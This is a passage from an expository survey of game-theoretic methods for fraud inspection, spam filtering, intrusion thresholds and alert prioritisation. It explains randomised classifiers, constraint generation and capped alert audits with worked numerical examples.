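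*q* = 0.5 − 0.25(−1)^x₁ − 0.25(−1)^x₂.

For 00, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For 01, the last term changes sign, giving 0.5. For 11, both terms change sign, giving 1. Each suspicious feature therefore adds 50 percentage points to the chance of inspection. Because the parity of both features has a weight of zero, the formula needs only three numbers to describe the four inspection probabilities.

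To find the weight of a parity, multiply it by *q* for each pattern and take the average over all patterns. The small bank's best policy, with probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, comes out as

*q* = 0.4375 − 0.1875(−1)^x₁ − 0.1875(−1)^x₂ − 0.0625(−1)^(x₁+x₂).

The last term is there because the two features together add less than the sum of what each adds alone.

With 20 features there are about a million parities, as many as there are patterns, so using all of them saves nothing. A policy that uses only a few parities is much smaller. For example, only 211 parities involve at most two of the 20 features, so a policy built from them has 211 unknown weights instead of a million unknown probabilities. Li and Vorobeychik estimate which small set of parities to use, then compute the weights with a linear program.

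The budget is easy to write in terms of the weights. The defender needs only the average value of each parity over its traffic, which it can estimate from a sample of cases. At the small bank, 86% of purchases are small and 14% are large, so the parity of the first feature averages 0.72. The parity of the second feature also averages 0.72, and that of both averages 0.6. The share of purchases that the bank inspects is therefore

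0.4375 − 0.1875 × 0.72 − 0.1875 × 0.72 − 0.0625 × 0.6 = 0.13,

which is 130 out of 1,000.

The defender does worse if it leaves out a parity that the best policy needs. If the bank only deletes the last term, the remaining formula requires 167.5 inspections a day, which exceeds the budget, so the bank has to solve the program again with the three remaining parities. The best points system inspects about 46% of the 10 and 01 cases and 93% of the 11 cases, and the fraudster's payoff rises from 2 to 2.14. The bank inspects more 11 cases than it needs to because, under a points system, it can't inspect 10 and 01 cases often enough without also inspecting 11 cases more often.

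Leaving out one of the four terms causes a loss of 7%. With 20 features, the loss could be much smaller or much larger, depending on how attackers' values combine. If only one rare combination of five features makes a good disguise, a policy limited to parities of one or two features can't raise the inspection rate for that combination alone, so it has to inspect many harmless cases more often too.

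### Adding constraints only when the attacker finds a gap

Parities reduce the number of unknowns but leave a best-response constraint for every pair. Most of those constraints make no difference, since an attacker wouldn't choose most disguises under any sensible policy. Constraint generation is a way to find the ones that matter:

1. Solve the linear program with only a few of the best-response constraints.
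2. Work out each attacker's best response to the resulting policy.
3. If an attacker can get more than the program's value for *v*(*x*), add the constraint for the disguise he would use.
4. Solve again, and repeat until no attacker can do better than the program predicts.

For the small bank, the algorithm can start with only the constraint for an undisguised fraud. Inspecting anything except 11 then does not improve the program's objective.

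| Round | Disguises with a constraint | Payoff in the program | Inspection of 11, 10, 01 and 00 | Best response | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 11, 10 | 0.33 | 96%, 92%, 0, 0 | 01 | 4 |
| 3 | 11, 10, 01 | 2 | 75%, 50%, 50%, 0 | any of the four | 2 |

In round 1, patterns 01 and 10 are equally good for the fraudster, so the algorithm could have added the constraint for either. In round 3, he can't get more than 2, so the algorithm stops without ever having to add the constraint for 00.

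The defender can also use the two payoff columns to see how close it is to the best policy. A program with missing constraints is easier to satisfy, so its payoff can't be higher than the true minimum. The actual payoff is never below that minimum, because it comes from a policy the defender can use. After round 2, the bank knows that the best achievable payoff lies between 0.33 and 4. A defender short of computing time could stop once the two numbers are close and accept a nearly optimal policy.

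The shortcuts work well together. Suppose a defender has records of 500 attacks, each with different features, and uses the 211 parities. Its linear program has 711 unknowns, the 211 weights and a payoff for each of the 500 attackers. Each of the roughly 524 million pairs of a recorded attack and a possible disguise still adds a constraint. But in a linear program with 711 unknowns, some set of at most 711 constraints is always enough to give the same minimum. Constraint generation finds such a set without listing all the others, although it may add some unnecessary constraints. The defender can handle the requirement that every *q*(*x*) lie between 0 and 1 the same way, adding it for a pattern only when the current weights violate it.

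Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* also uses constraint generation to train a classifier that resists evasion. Yan and colleagues apply the same idea to scheduling alert audits, but they use column generation, which adds unknowns instead of constraints.

### When the best response is only approximate

Step 2 of the algorithm requires its own search, since each attacker has about a million disguises to choose from. The search can skip many of them because each change reduces the value of the attack. If every changed feature halves that value, and the search has already found a disguise that gives the attacker a tenth of his full value, it can ignore every disguise with four or more changes, since those keep at most a sixteenth of the value even if nobody inspects them. That leaves 1,351 disguises to check.

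If changes are easy to make, the search can't rule out as many disguises, and the defender may have to use a quicker method that sometimes misses the best one. A common method changes one feature at a time and stops when no single change helps. Suppose the small bank has 240 inspections and its program has constraints only for 11, 10 and 01. The program inspects all 240 cases with those patterns and calculates the fraudster's payoff as 0. Starting from 11, the quick search tries 10 and 01, finds that neither is better, and stops without trying 00, where the fraudster would get 2. With a constraint for 00, the bank would have spread its inspections over all four patterns and limited his payoff to 1.75.

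An approximate search therefore gives the bank a slightly worse policy and a much larger error in its beliefs about that policy. The bank thinks it has eliminated fraud, but the fraudster still takes 2 each time.

A disguise that isn't the attacker's best can still be added if the current solution violates its constraint, because that constraint belongs in the full program anyway. An exact search is needed only to decide when to stop. Vorobeychik uses this in a different problem, where the defender chooses security measures against attackers who plan a series of steps. A fast planner finds most of the attacker's responses, and a slow, exact calculation is run at the end to confirm that the attacker has nothing better. The result is still provably optimal for the defender.

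The exact check doesn't reveal a poor choice of parities. If the small bank uses the three-parity points system, constraint generation ends with both numbers at 2.14, even though a fourth parity would bring the payoff down to 2. To find that out, the defender has to add parities and see whether the payoff falls.

### Tests on spam

Li and Vorobeychik report that their approach was effective in extensive experiments. In the 2013 slides, Vorobeychik describes tests of the earlier model, which had no parities, on email from 2005 to 2008, half of it spam. He trained on the 2005 messages and tested on all four years. He reports a 10 to 20% improvement over the baseline on the real spam. Against a simulated spammer who chose the best response, the improvement over the alternatives was nearly 100% in some cases, even with a simple naive Bayes classifier supplying *p*(*x*).

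The second result is less surprising given that the simulated spammer maximised the payoff that the policy was designed to limit. Two further tests made the policy's assumptions about the attacker less accurate, with almost no effect on the result. In one, the attacker model's parameters were off by about 30%. In the other, the spammer's attacks lost value with distance according to a different formula. In all these simulations the spammer knew *q*(*x*), and Vorobeychik lists dropping that assumption as future work. The mail data also differs greatly from card payments, where fraud is far rarer.

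### From an average to an exact number of inspections

The budget in the linear program limits the average number of inspections. If the small bank decides on each purchase separately, inspecting an 11 with 75% probability and a 10 or 01 with 50% probability, it averages 130 inspections a day. The daily number has a standard deviation of about 7.6 and exceeds 140 on about one day in twelve. A team that can open only 130 cases a day has to drop some on busy days, and if it drops the last ones to arrive, fraudsters will learn to make their purchases late in the day.

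With only four patterns, the bank can avoid this by randomly selecting 30 of the 40 purchases in pattern 11 and 50 from each of the next two patterns. With a million patterns and a thousand purchases a day, most patterns have at most one purchase on a given day, and the bank can't inspect part of a purchase.

Systematic sampling solves the problem. The bank puts the day's cases in a row and gives each one a stretch of a line as long as its inspection probability. It then picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, marks that point and every point a whole number further along, and inspects the cases whose stretches contain a mark. Suppose there are four cases and the bank can inspect two:

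| Case | Inspection probability | Stretch of the line |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1.25 to 1.75 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 1.75 to 2 |

If the starting point is 0.3, the marks fall at 0.3 and 1.3, and the bank inspects the first and third cases. If it is 0.8, the marks fall at 0.8 and 1.8, and the bank inspects the second and fourth. The line is two units long, so there are always two marks. No stretch is longer than one unit, so no case gets two marks, and the chance that a case gets one equals the length of its stretch. The fourth case gets a mark only when the starting point is above 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time.

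If the probabilities add up to 130.4, the method gives 130 inspections on some days and 131 on others. The sum is further from the budget when the day's traffic differs from the *D*(*x*) in the program. With 10% more purchases of every kind, the small bank's probabilities add up to 143. The bank could cut them all by the same proportion to get back to 130, but the fraudster would then return to undisguised frauds, which would be worth 2.55. Solving the program again for the day's actual traffic limits him to 2.21.

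The order of the cases matters too. In the table, the bank always inspects exactly one of the second and third cases, so a fraudster who could place a fraud in each would be sure to get one through. If every purchase had a 10% probability of inspection and the bank processed them in order of arrival, it would inspect every tenth purchase, and anyone who saw one inspection would know that the next nine purchases would not be inspected. The bank can prevent both problems by collecting purchases into batches and shuffling each batch before it draws the starting point, if it can hold payments that long.

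## When does randomising help, and over which decision rules?

The budgeted linear program can set a separate inspection probability for every pattern, but many defenders have fewer options. A company may have two malware detectors, or one with an adjustable threshold, and must decide whether to switch between detectors or thresholds at random or always use the best one. Whether randomising helps depends on what the attacker wants and which rules the defender can mix.

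### A good classifier is easy to copy

A defender who always uses the same classifier risks having an attacker copy it. Vorobeychik and Li prove that the attacker can do this efficiently whenever the defender could learn the classifier efficiently. Suppose the defender trained a spam filter on labelled emails. An attacker who collects emails and the filter's verdicts on them can run the same learning algorithm, using the verdicts as labels. His task is easier than the defender's because at least one rule of the right type, the filter itself, fits his labels perfectly. With enough examples, his copy will agree with the filter on as large a share of ordinary emails as he likes, but it could still disagree on the unusual email he wants to send.

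Copying is harder if the defender switches between two classifiers at random, case by case. Let *p* be the probability that it uses the less accurate one, and let Δ be the share of cases on which the two disagree. If the attacker copies the more accurate classifier, he wrongly predicts the verdict when the defender uses the other one and the two disagree, which happens with probability *p*Δ. If he copies the less accurate one, his error is (1 − *p*)Δ. He does best to copy whichever classifier the defender uses more, which leaves him an error of

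Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

If the two classifiers disagree on 20% of cases, the attacker's error is at most 10%, and it reaches that maximum when the defender uses each classifier half of the time.

Vorobeychik and Li tested both results on email from Enron. They trained two common spam filters, naive Bayes and the support vector machine (SVM), and had a simulated attacker copy each one using the algorithm that had trained it. The copies were largely accurate, more so for the SVM, which was also the better filter. The researchers then divided the features into two groups, trained a classifier on each and switched between the two classifiers at random. This made the attacker's copies much less accurate, but the effect shrank as the defender trained on more email, because the two classifiers grew more alike.

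### Mixing equally or not at all

Switching has a drawback, since the defender sometimes uses its less accurate classifier. Vorobeychik and Li weigh the two effects with a number β between 0 and 1, which measures how much the defender cares about misleading the attacker. If the less accurate classifier errs on a share ε₁ of cases and the more accurate one on ε₂, the defender chooses *p* to maximise

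βΔ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) − (1 − β)[*p*ε₁ + (1 − *p*)ε₂].

Suppose the defender starts at *p* = 0 and gradually raises *p*. Up to one half, each increase adds to the attacker's error at the rate βΔ and costs accuracy at the rate (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂). Both rates are constant, so if the first increase is worthwhile, so is every other one up to one half. Beyond that point the attacker copies the less accurate classifier instead, and raising *p* makes his copy better while making the defender's decisions worse. The defender should therefore mix equally if

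βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂),

and use only the more accurate classifier if βΔ is smaller. If the two sides are equal, any *p* from 0 to one half is equally good.

For example, suppose the classifiers err on 14% and 10% of cases and disagree on 20%. (The most they could disagree on is 24%, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree.) The defender should randomise between them if 0.2β > 0.04(1 − β), that is, when β > 1/6. The defender should never use the less accurate classifier at β = 0.16, but should use it half of the time at β = 0.17. Vorobeychik and Li had expected the probabilities to shift gradually towards the better classifier as its accuracy advantage grew.

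### One careful attack or many careless ones

An attacker doesn't profit from an accurate copy until he uses it, so Vorobeychik and Li also model the attacks themselves.

A targeted attacker, such as a criminal who writes malware to steal one company's designs, needs only one attack to succeed. He picks one of the two classifiers and finds an attack that it misses. The attack succeeds if the defender uses that classifier. If the defender uses the other one, Vorobeychik and Li assume that the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. His overall chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)Δ if he evades the less accurate classifier and 1 − *p*Δ if he evades the more accurate one. He chooses the option with the higher chance, which the defender minimises by setting *p* to one half. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, which is 90% in the example, compared with 100% against a single classifier.

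The error rates do not affect this choice, because a targeted attacker always finds a mistake to exploit, but they do limit how much mixing can help. Two classifiers with error rates of 1% and 2% can disagree on at most 3% of cases, so a targeted attack on them succeeds at least 98.5% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li point out that the model therefore favours pairs of bad classifiers that disagree a lot, which they call unreasonable in practice.

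The assumption behind the 90% may understate the benefit of mixing. In the example, both classifiers are wrong on the same 2% of cases, so the more accurate one is right on six in seven of the cases that the other gets wrong. If attacks follow the same pattern, most attacks that evade one classifier will fail against the other, and equal mixing will let through at most 60% of attacks. But an attacker who can find a case that both classifiers miss will succeed every time, whatever probabilities the defender uses.

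Indiscriminate attacks affect a broad class of cases that the attacker doesn't pick one by one. In the simplest model, an attack spoils a fixed share of decisions whichever classifier the defender uses, and the classifiers make their usual errors on the rest. Randomising then increases the total error because it uses the less accurate classifier more often. If the attack spoils 30% of decisions, the total error is 37% with the more accurate classifier alone and 38.4% with an equal mix of the two.

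Randomising can help if the less accurate classifier is harder to attack. Suppose an attack aimed at it spoils only 20% of decisions, and the attacker always aims at the classifier that best fits what he observes. By using each classifier half the time, the defender can lead him to aim at the harder target and reduce the total error to 29.6%. This works only because the attacker doesn't compare how much damage each attack would do. If he did, he would aim at the easier target, and the defender would do better using only the more accurate classifier.

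### When no attack can beat both rules

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) shows that the best randomised classifier is never worse than the best fixed one, because a defender who can randomise can also choose not to. The paper studies people who change their features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. The decision-maker announces a probability distribution over classifiers and draws a new classifier for each person.

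They also prove that randomising is strictly better when the best fixed classifier makes some errors and there are two equally good classifiers that some people can't game at the same time. Those people have to gamble on one of the two or give up. The proof assumes that people's best response to a classifier is the one that harms it most. This assumption fits attackers better than loan applicants, since a qualified applicant who adjusts his application may help the lender reach the right decision.

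Two thresholds on the same score don't meet this condition, because an attack that stays under the lower threshold passes both. Randomising between them can still help by making the attacker choose a weaker attack.

### Mixing thresholds

If the threshold is fixed, attackers can stay just below it. In the model of Lisý and colleagues, the defender picks a threshold and the attacker picks a strength, such as the number of passwords he tries per second. If the strength is at or below the threshold, the attacker gets a reward that grows with the strength. If it is higher, the defender detects him and he incurs a penalty. He can also choose not to attack, for a payoff of zero.

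The defender incurs losses from false alarms, from missed attacks by people who never adapt to the threshold, and from the adaptive attack if it gets through. The classifier's ROC curve gives the false-alarm rate and the detection rate for non-adaptive attacks at each threshold.

The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out attackers who never adapt. The defender can set its threshold at 10 guesses per second or at 4. The attacker earns 1 for each guess per second if undetected and incurs a penalty of 2 if detected. The defender loses whatever the attacker earns, plus 1 from false alarms at the high threshold or 5 at the low one.

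| Defender's threshold | Attacker's rate | Loss from the attack | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Always 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Each half of the time | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

When the defender mixes, an attack at 10 gets through half of the time and earns 10/2 − 2/2 = 4 on average, no more than the attacker can earn safely at 4. If the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, he slows down to 4. The defender then faces the same weak attack as under the low threshold, but has the extra false alarms only half of the time.

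Like the bank that inspects one purchase a day, the defender loses more if the two sides choose at the same time. It still randomises equally, but the attacker attacks at 10 with probability 40%, which raises the defender's average loss from 7 to 7.4. Committing first helps the defender here because the penalty hurts the attacker without benefiting the defender. Without a penalty, the defender would lose 7.4 whether it committed first or both sides chose at the same time.

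Lisý and colleagues computed both solutions for ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. They assumed equal numbers of adaptive and non-adaptive attackers, a loss of 15 for false alarms, a penalty of 2 and a reward of up to 10. In one Stackelberg solution, the defender uses a high threshold 54% of the time and lower ones often enough that the attacker chooses the lowest threshold in the mix. The attack is then less than half as strong as it would be against the best fixed threshold.

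| Solution, for 34 ROC curves | Saving over the best fixed threshold | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg equilibrium | 5% to 20% | 15% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5% to 14% | 9% |

The best fixed threshold already takes an adaptive attacker into account, so the savings come from randomising. However, only the ROC curves were measured. The study assumed the costs and the attacker's behaviour, and nobody observed real attackers slowing down.

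Lisý and colleagues prove that the exact optimum sometimes requires infinitely many thresholds, but that a modest number gets close to it. In their tests, even two thresholds saved a substantial amount. With a higher penalty, the defender can use the low threshold less often. In the small example, raising the penalty from 2 to 5 reduces the low threshold's share from 50% to 40%.

Engineers also mix thresholds to repair a dent in an ROC curve, even when there are no attackers to consider. They can replace a threshold in the dent with a random choice between one on either side, which keeps the false-alarm rate the same and raises the detection rate. Lisý and colleagues show that this substitution is no longer safe when attackers adapt. An attacker facing a fixed threshold of 7 has an incentive to attack at 7, while one facing a mix of 4 and 10 has an incentive to attack at 4 or 10, which may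 do a very different amount of damage.

### Thresholds on what the attacker gains

Lisý and colleagues take the classifier's score as given. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, instead let the defender randomise over every possible rule for flagging cases. They prove that the defender loses nothing by using only threshold rules, which flag every pattern whose reward to the attacker is at least a certain amount. With ten patterns, only 11 of the 1,024 possible rules are threshold rules.

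The proof has three steps.

1. Both sides' payoffs depend only on the probability that the defender flags each pattern. It makes no difference which combination of rules produces those probabilities.
2. The defender should flag more rewarding patterns at least as often as less rewarding ones. An attacker who uses two patterns must expect the same payoff from both, so the one with the larger reward must carry the larger risk. If he never uses a pattern, flagging it only causes false alarms.
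3. A mixture of thresholds can produce any set of probabilities that rises with the reward.

The inspection-budget example illustrates the last step, although its payoffs are different. With 100 inspections, the best policy inspects half of the A cases, a sixth of the B cases and no C cases. The defender gets the same probabilities by randomising over the three patterns, inspecting both A and B with probability 1/6, only A with probability 1/3, and nothing with probability 1/2.

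In a numerical example from Dritsoula and colleagues, a user can access a server up to 100 times, and normal users do so 20 times on average. An attacker gains 1 from each access. If the defender flags him, he keeps those gains but loses 120 in future opportunities. One user in five is an attacker, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm.

The defender picks each threshold in a range with probability 1/120, which is the extra reward from one more access divided by the attacker's penalty for being detected. These parameters imply that the range runs from 24 to 100 accesses, and that the defender flags nobody the remaining 36% of the time.

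| Accesses | Chance of being flagged | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 23 | 0 | 23 |
| 35 | 10% | 23 |
| 59 | 30% | 23 |
| 100 | 64% | 23 |

The attacker is indifferent between all the options from 23 accesses up, but if he used one number of accesses too often, the defender would do better to flag it every time. There are four normal users for each attacker, so by flagging a given number of accesses, the defender loses 4 × 140 times the share of normal users who make that many and gains 120 times the probability that the attacker does. The loss and gain are equal when the attacker's probability is about 4.7 times the normal share. He therefore imitates the most active normal users. About 19% of normal users make 24 or more accesses, while he does so 88% of the time and otherwise makes exactly 23.

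With these probabilities, the threat of detection reduces the attacker's payoff to 23, from the 100 he would get by making all 100 accesses if there were no classifier. The defender flags him only about 2% of the time, which would look like a failure in an ordinary accuracy test, and flags fewer than 1 in 200 normal users. If the defender weighted false alarms twice as heavily, the lowest threshold would move up and the attacker's payoff would rise to 25.

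Dritsoula and colleagues solve the game for players who move at the same time. Committing first wouldn't help their defender, because the defender gains from detection exactly what the attacker loses, and the attacker can't influence the number of false alarms. The defender's randomised strategy already gives the best guarantee against any attacker, including one whose behaviour is fixed in advance.

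The assumption that an attacker keeps his reward after detection fits an app that earns money from fake clicks before the store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues say it doesn't fit a spam filter, which stops the email before anyone reads it, and it doesn't fit a bank that blocks a fraudulent payment either. They also assume a single type of attacker whose rewards the defender knows. Later work by Roussillon and Loiseau allows for uncertainty about the attacker.

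### Randomising the classifier itself

A defender can also randomise while training a classifier. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) does this for a linear SVM, which scores a case by a weighted sum of its features. The defender chooses a probability distribution over the weights, the attacker chooses one over his altered cases, and an algorithm searches for a Nash equilibrium.

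The result was tested on handwritten digits, email and PDF files, with malware in about half of the PDFs. Each test fixed the false-alarm rate at 1% and measured how many cases an attacker got past the classifier as he made larger changes to them. On email and PDF files, the new classifier resisted these attacks much better than an ordinary SVM, but it was slightly worse at detecting unaltered PDF malware.

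The randomised classifier's advantage over the ordinary SVM is hard to credit to randomising, because an existing classifier with fixed weights, trained to withstand the worst changes an attacker could make, also did much better than the SVM in both tests. For spam, Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the success of both classifiers to more even weights, which force the attacker to change more features. They also gave the test attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier, so we can learn little from the tests about whether randomising hides anything from him. They leave the role of the probability distributions as an open question.

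### Why the mixtures differ

The theoretical results recommend very different mixtures.

| Model | What the attacker wants | Rules available | Treatment of false alarms | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vorobeychik and Li, targeted | one case that gets through | two classifiers | no effect on the choice | half and half |
| Vorobeychik and Li, indiscriminate | many wrong decisions | two classifiers | same as any other error | usually the more accurate one |
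| Lisý and colleagues | the strongest undetected attack | thresholds on a score | a cost for each | mostly high thresholds, sometimes low |
| Dritsoula and colleagues | a large reward, even if detected | any rule | a cost for each | thresholds weighted by the steps in reward |

Much of the difference comes from the attacker's goal. In Vorobeychik and Li's targeted model, every successful attack is worth the same and evading either classifier is equally useful, so the defender splits equally between them. The bank that can inspect either a large purchase or a small one also chooses between two rules, but the fraudster gains €300 if the large purchase goes uninspected and €100 if the small one does. The bank therefore does best by inspecting the large purchase 75% of the time and the small one 25%. If both frauds were worth €200, the best split would be equal.

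How much randomising helps depends on the decision rules available to the defender. A defender with two similar classifiers can't create much uncertainty, whatever probabilities it uses. With many thresholds, it can adjust the attacker's risk of being caught at each level of attack, which gives the attacker a reason to accept a smaller reward.

The loss from false alarms determines how often the defender should use its strictest rules. In the password example, raising that loss at the low threshold from 5 to 15 would make equal mixing worse than always using the high threshold. The defender would lose 4 from the attack and 8 from false alarms, or 12 in total, against 11 with the high threshold alone. The high threshold alone becomes better than equal mixing once the low threshold's false-alarm loss exceeds 13.

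### Under a hard cap on inspections

None of these results by itself proves that randomising helps a defender with a fixed number of inspections. Lisý et al. and Dritsoula et al. penalise the defender for false alarms but don't cap how many it can raise. Vorobeychik and Li count errors, Geary and Gouk set no limit on the number of favourable or unfavourable decisions, and Rota Bulò et al. fix the false-alarm rate rather than the number of alarms.

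In the solution that Lisý and colleagues describe, the defender spends 13.5% of its time at a threshold so low that it flags nearly 80% of harmless events. On a network with 10,000 harmless events a day, this threshold would raise almost 8,000 false alarms a day. A team that can inspect only 100 cases a day would leave nearly all of the alarms unopened, so the attacker would have little reason to fear the low threshold.

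A mixture that respects the cap only on average can do worse than a fixed rule. In the three-pattern example, suppose the defender draws one threshold each morning. It inspects nothing on half of the days, all 100 A cases on a third of them, and all 400 A and B cases on the rest. The average is 100 inspections a day, but a team that can inspect only 100 cases a day can't inspect all 400. If it inspects a random 100 of them instead, the overall chance of inspection falls from 50% to 37.5% for A and from about 17% to 4% for B. An attack as A is then worth 6.25, more than the 6 that the attacker gets when the team inspects every A case. Choosing 50 A cases and 50 B cases at random each day keeps to the cap and limits the attacker to 5.

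Geary and Gouk's simplest argument applies here too. A fixed policy is a special case of a random one, so the best random policy that respects the cap every day is at least as good as the best fixed policy that does. Whether it is strictly better depends on the attackers and the budget. Randomising does not help if no attacker can adapt, because ranking cases by expected loss is already optimal, or if the team can open every case.

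## How should a limited team divide its time among different kinds of alert?

Detection software sorts suspicious events into alert types, such as "port scan" or "employee opened a neighbour's record", and security staff see how many alerts of each type have come in. They rarely work from a table that lists every possible case. One type can cover many different attacks, and the number of alerts changes from day to day.

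Suppose a defender can inspect ten alerts a day and receives ten of type 1 and ten of type 2, including any that an attack sets off. An attack that escapes inspection is worth 8 to the attacker if it raises a type 1 alert and 4 if it raises a type 2 alert. An inspected attack is worth nothing. If the defender always starts with type 1, it never gets to type 2, so the attacker uses a type 2 attack and earns 4. If the defender instead starts with type 1 with probability 2/3 and with type 2 otherwise, a type 1 attack escapes inspection with probability 1/3 and a type 2 attack with probability 2/3. Either attack then earns 8/3 on average, or about 2.67.

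The defender would get the same result by giving two thirds of its inspections to type 1 and one third to type 2 every day. Random orders and fixed splits stop being equivalent once the number of alerts varies.

### Strict priority orders

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) studies a defender that randomly chooses the order in which to inspect alert types. Staff inspect all alerts of one type, in random order, before moving on to the next, and stop when the budget runs out. The attacker knows the probability of each order of types, but neither side knows how many false alerts will arrive.

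Now suppose the number of type 1 alerts is uncertain, with five on half of the days and 15 on the other half, while type 2 still produces ten. The attacker must choose his attack before knowing which kind of day it is. If the defender starts with type 1, it inspects all five type 1 alerts and half of the type 2 alerts on a quiet day, but only ten of the 15 type 1 alerts and none of type 2 on a busy day. On average, a type 1 attack then has a five in six chance of inspection and a type 2 attack has a one in four chance. The best mixture of orders starts with type 1 about 83% of the time and limits the attacker's expected payoff to 2.48.

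An attack in this model can raise alerts of several types, and the defender catches it by inspecting any one of them. Laszka and colleagues prove that this makes the best mixture of orders NP-hard to find, which means that a fast method for finding it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. Suppose each type takes one inspection to check and the defender has five inspections. To catch every possible attack, the defender must find five types that together cover all the attacks. This is the set cover problem, which belongs to that family.

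The number of possible orders is also a difficulty, because ten alert types can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Laszka and colleagues use column generation, which starts with a few orders, finds the best mixture of them, and then looks for another order that would improve the mixture. To evaluate an order, they need the probability that it catches each attack, which depends on every possible combination of false-alert counts. They avoid listing these combinations by working backwards from the last type and tracking only the remaining budget.

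The defender's definition of the types also matters. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Laszka (2017) sorts alerts from computers that run physical equipment according to the size of the anomaly and whether it affects sensing or control. Broader types leave the defender fewer orders to consider, but the defender then cannot favour one kind of alert over another within a type.

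### Analysts who work at different speeds

In *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (2017), Schlenker, Xu and colleagues let the time needed to check an alert vary with the alert and the analyst, whereas a budget stated as a number of inspections treats every check as equally long. They developed their model with experts from the US Air Force, whose systems raise millions of alerts a day, of which thousands remain after automatic screening. The defender groups alerts by severity and by the system they come from, then assigns them to analysts who differ in speed and expertise.

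In exchange, the model simplifies the alerts. Both sides know from past averages how many alerts to expect in each group, and every alert in a group has the same chance of being inspected. The attacker picks a system and a method of attack. Each method raises alerts of different severities with known probabilities. For example, an attempt to overload a server might raise a high-severity alert 80% of the time.

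The best assignment is NP-hard to compute even with a single analyst, because analysts can't finish a fraction of an alert. If each alert takes 40% of a shift, a linear program that ignores this may assign an analyst 2.5 alerts per shift on average. She can finish at most two, so no random choice among feasible assignments can average 2.5. Schlenker and colleagues therefore add whole-number limits, such as "at most two alerts of this severity for this analyst", and search for the ones that are best for the defender. A faster version tries only limits close to the linear program's answer. On small problems, it lost less than 1% compared with the full search and ran up to 100 times faster.

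In randomly generated games with ten analysts, 20 systems and four alert types, the defender's average loss under the game-theoretic assignment was 7.52. That was 17% lower than the average of 9.09 when analysts took the most severe alerts from the most critical systems first. When they took alerts at random, the average was 9.65. Both simple methods overprotected some systems and neglected others. These results come from games in which the losses were random numbers between 1 and 10 and the attacker behaved exactly as the model assumes.

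### A cap for each type

Inspecting alert types in a strict order works badly on busy days. In the example, 15 type 1 alerts use up all ten inspections whenever the defender starts with them. Yan and colleagues add a cap on how much of the budget each type can use. The defender still draws the order at random, but the caps stay the same.

Suppose the defender caps type 1 at seven inspections and type 2 at five, and starts with type 1 five times in seven. The caps add up to 12, more than the budget of ten, so that the defender can use inspections left over from one type on the other. On a quiet day it inspects all five type 1 alerts and five of the type 2 alerts, whichever type it starts with. On a busy day it inspects seven type 1 alerts and three type 2 alerts if it starts with type 1, and five of each if it starts with type 2. The attacker's payoff falls from 2.48 to 2.29, and no policy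 with ten inspections can lower it further if the attacker doesn't know whether the day is quiet or busy.

Yan and colleagues apply the model to hospital employees who might look at patients' records without a good reason. Each employee can open one record or do nothing. An employee who opens one gains something if nobody inspects the alert, is penalised if somebody does, and loses a small amount either way. The defender minimises the sum of the employees' best expected payoffs.

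The caps are hard to choose. Yan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the defender can use only one order. Their proof relies on the knapsack problem, in which someone has to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. They therefore search for good caps by trial and error:

1. Start with caps so high that they almost never restrict anything.
2. Cut one cap by a fixed step, such as 20%, and compute the best mixture of orders for the new caps. Do this for each cap in turn and keep the cut that helps most.
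3. If no cut of that size helps, try larger ones. If no cut to a single cap helps, cut two caps at once, then three, and so on.
4. After every improvement, go back to single caps. Stop when no cut to any group of caps helps.

Step 2 uses column generation. The algorithm builds each new order one alert type at a time, choosing whichever type looks best at that point, rather than searching all orders for the best one to add.

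Yan and colleagues ran a test with four alert types, small enough that they could check every possible set of caps. With steps of 20%, the search came within 1% of the optimum on average while trying only 2.5% of the possible sets. With ten inspections for an average of 19 alerts, the best policy capped every type at three and mixed four orders.

### Hospital records and credit applications

The larger tests used real alert counts. Yan and colleagues took alerts from 28 workdays of logs at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, raised when an employee and a patient shared a surname, an address, a department or a neighbourhood. They sorted these alerts into seven types, which together averaged about 421 a day. They then sampled 50 employees and 50 patients and treated every employee as a potential snooper.

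They compared their game-theoretic policy with three others for budgets from 10 to 100 inspections a day. One used good caps but took the types in a random order, another used random caps with the best orders for them, and the third inspected the most harmful types first. The game-theoretic policy gave the hospital the lowest losses. The harm-first policy did very badly because employees could predict it. At a budget of 20, the random-order policy did almost as well as the game-theoretic one, because the order mattered less when the game-theoretic caps left four of the seven types with no inspections.

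With 90 or more inspections, the game-theoretic policy deterred every employee in the test, but a hospital probably shouldn't expect to do as well. With the gains and penalties used in the test, making all seven kinds of snooping unprofitable would take about 180 inspections at average daily counts. Half as many were probably enough because the sampled employees couldn't commit every kind of violation. Yan and colleagues also chose the gains and penalties themselves and say that a real hospital would need expert estimates.

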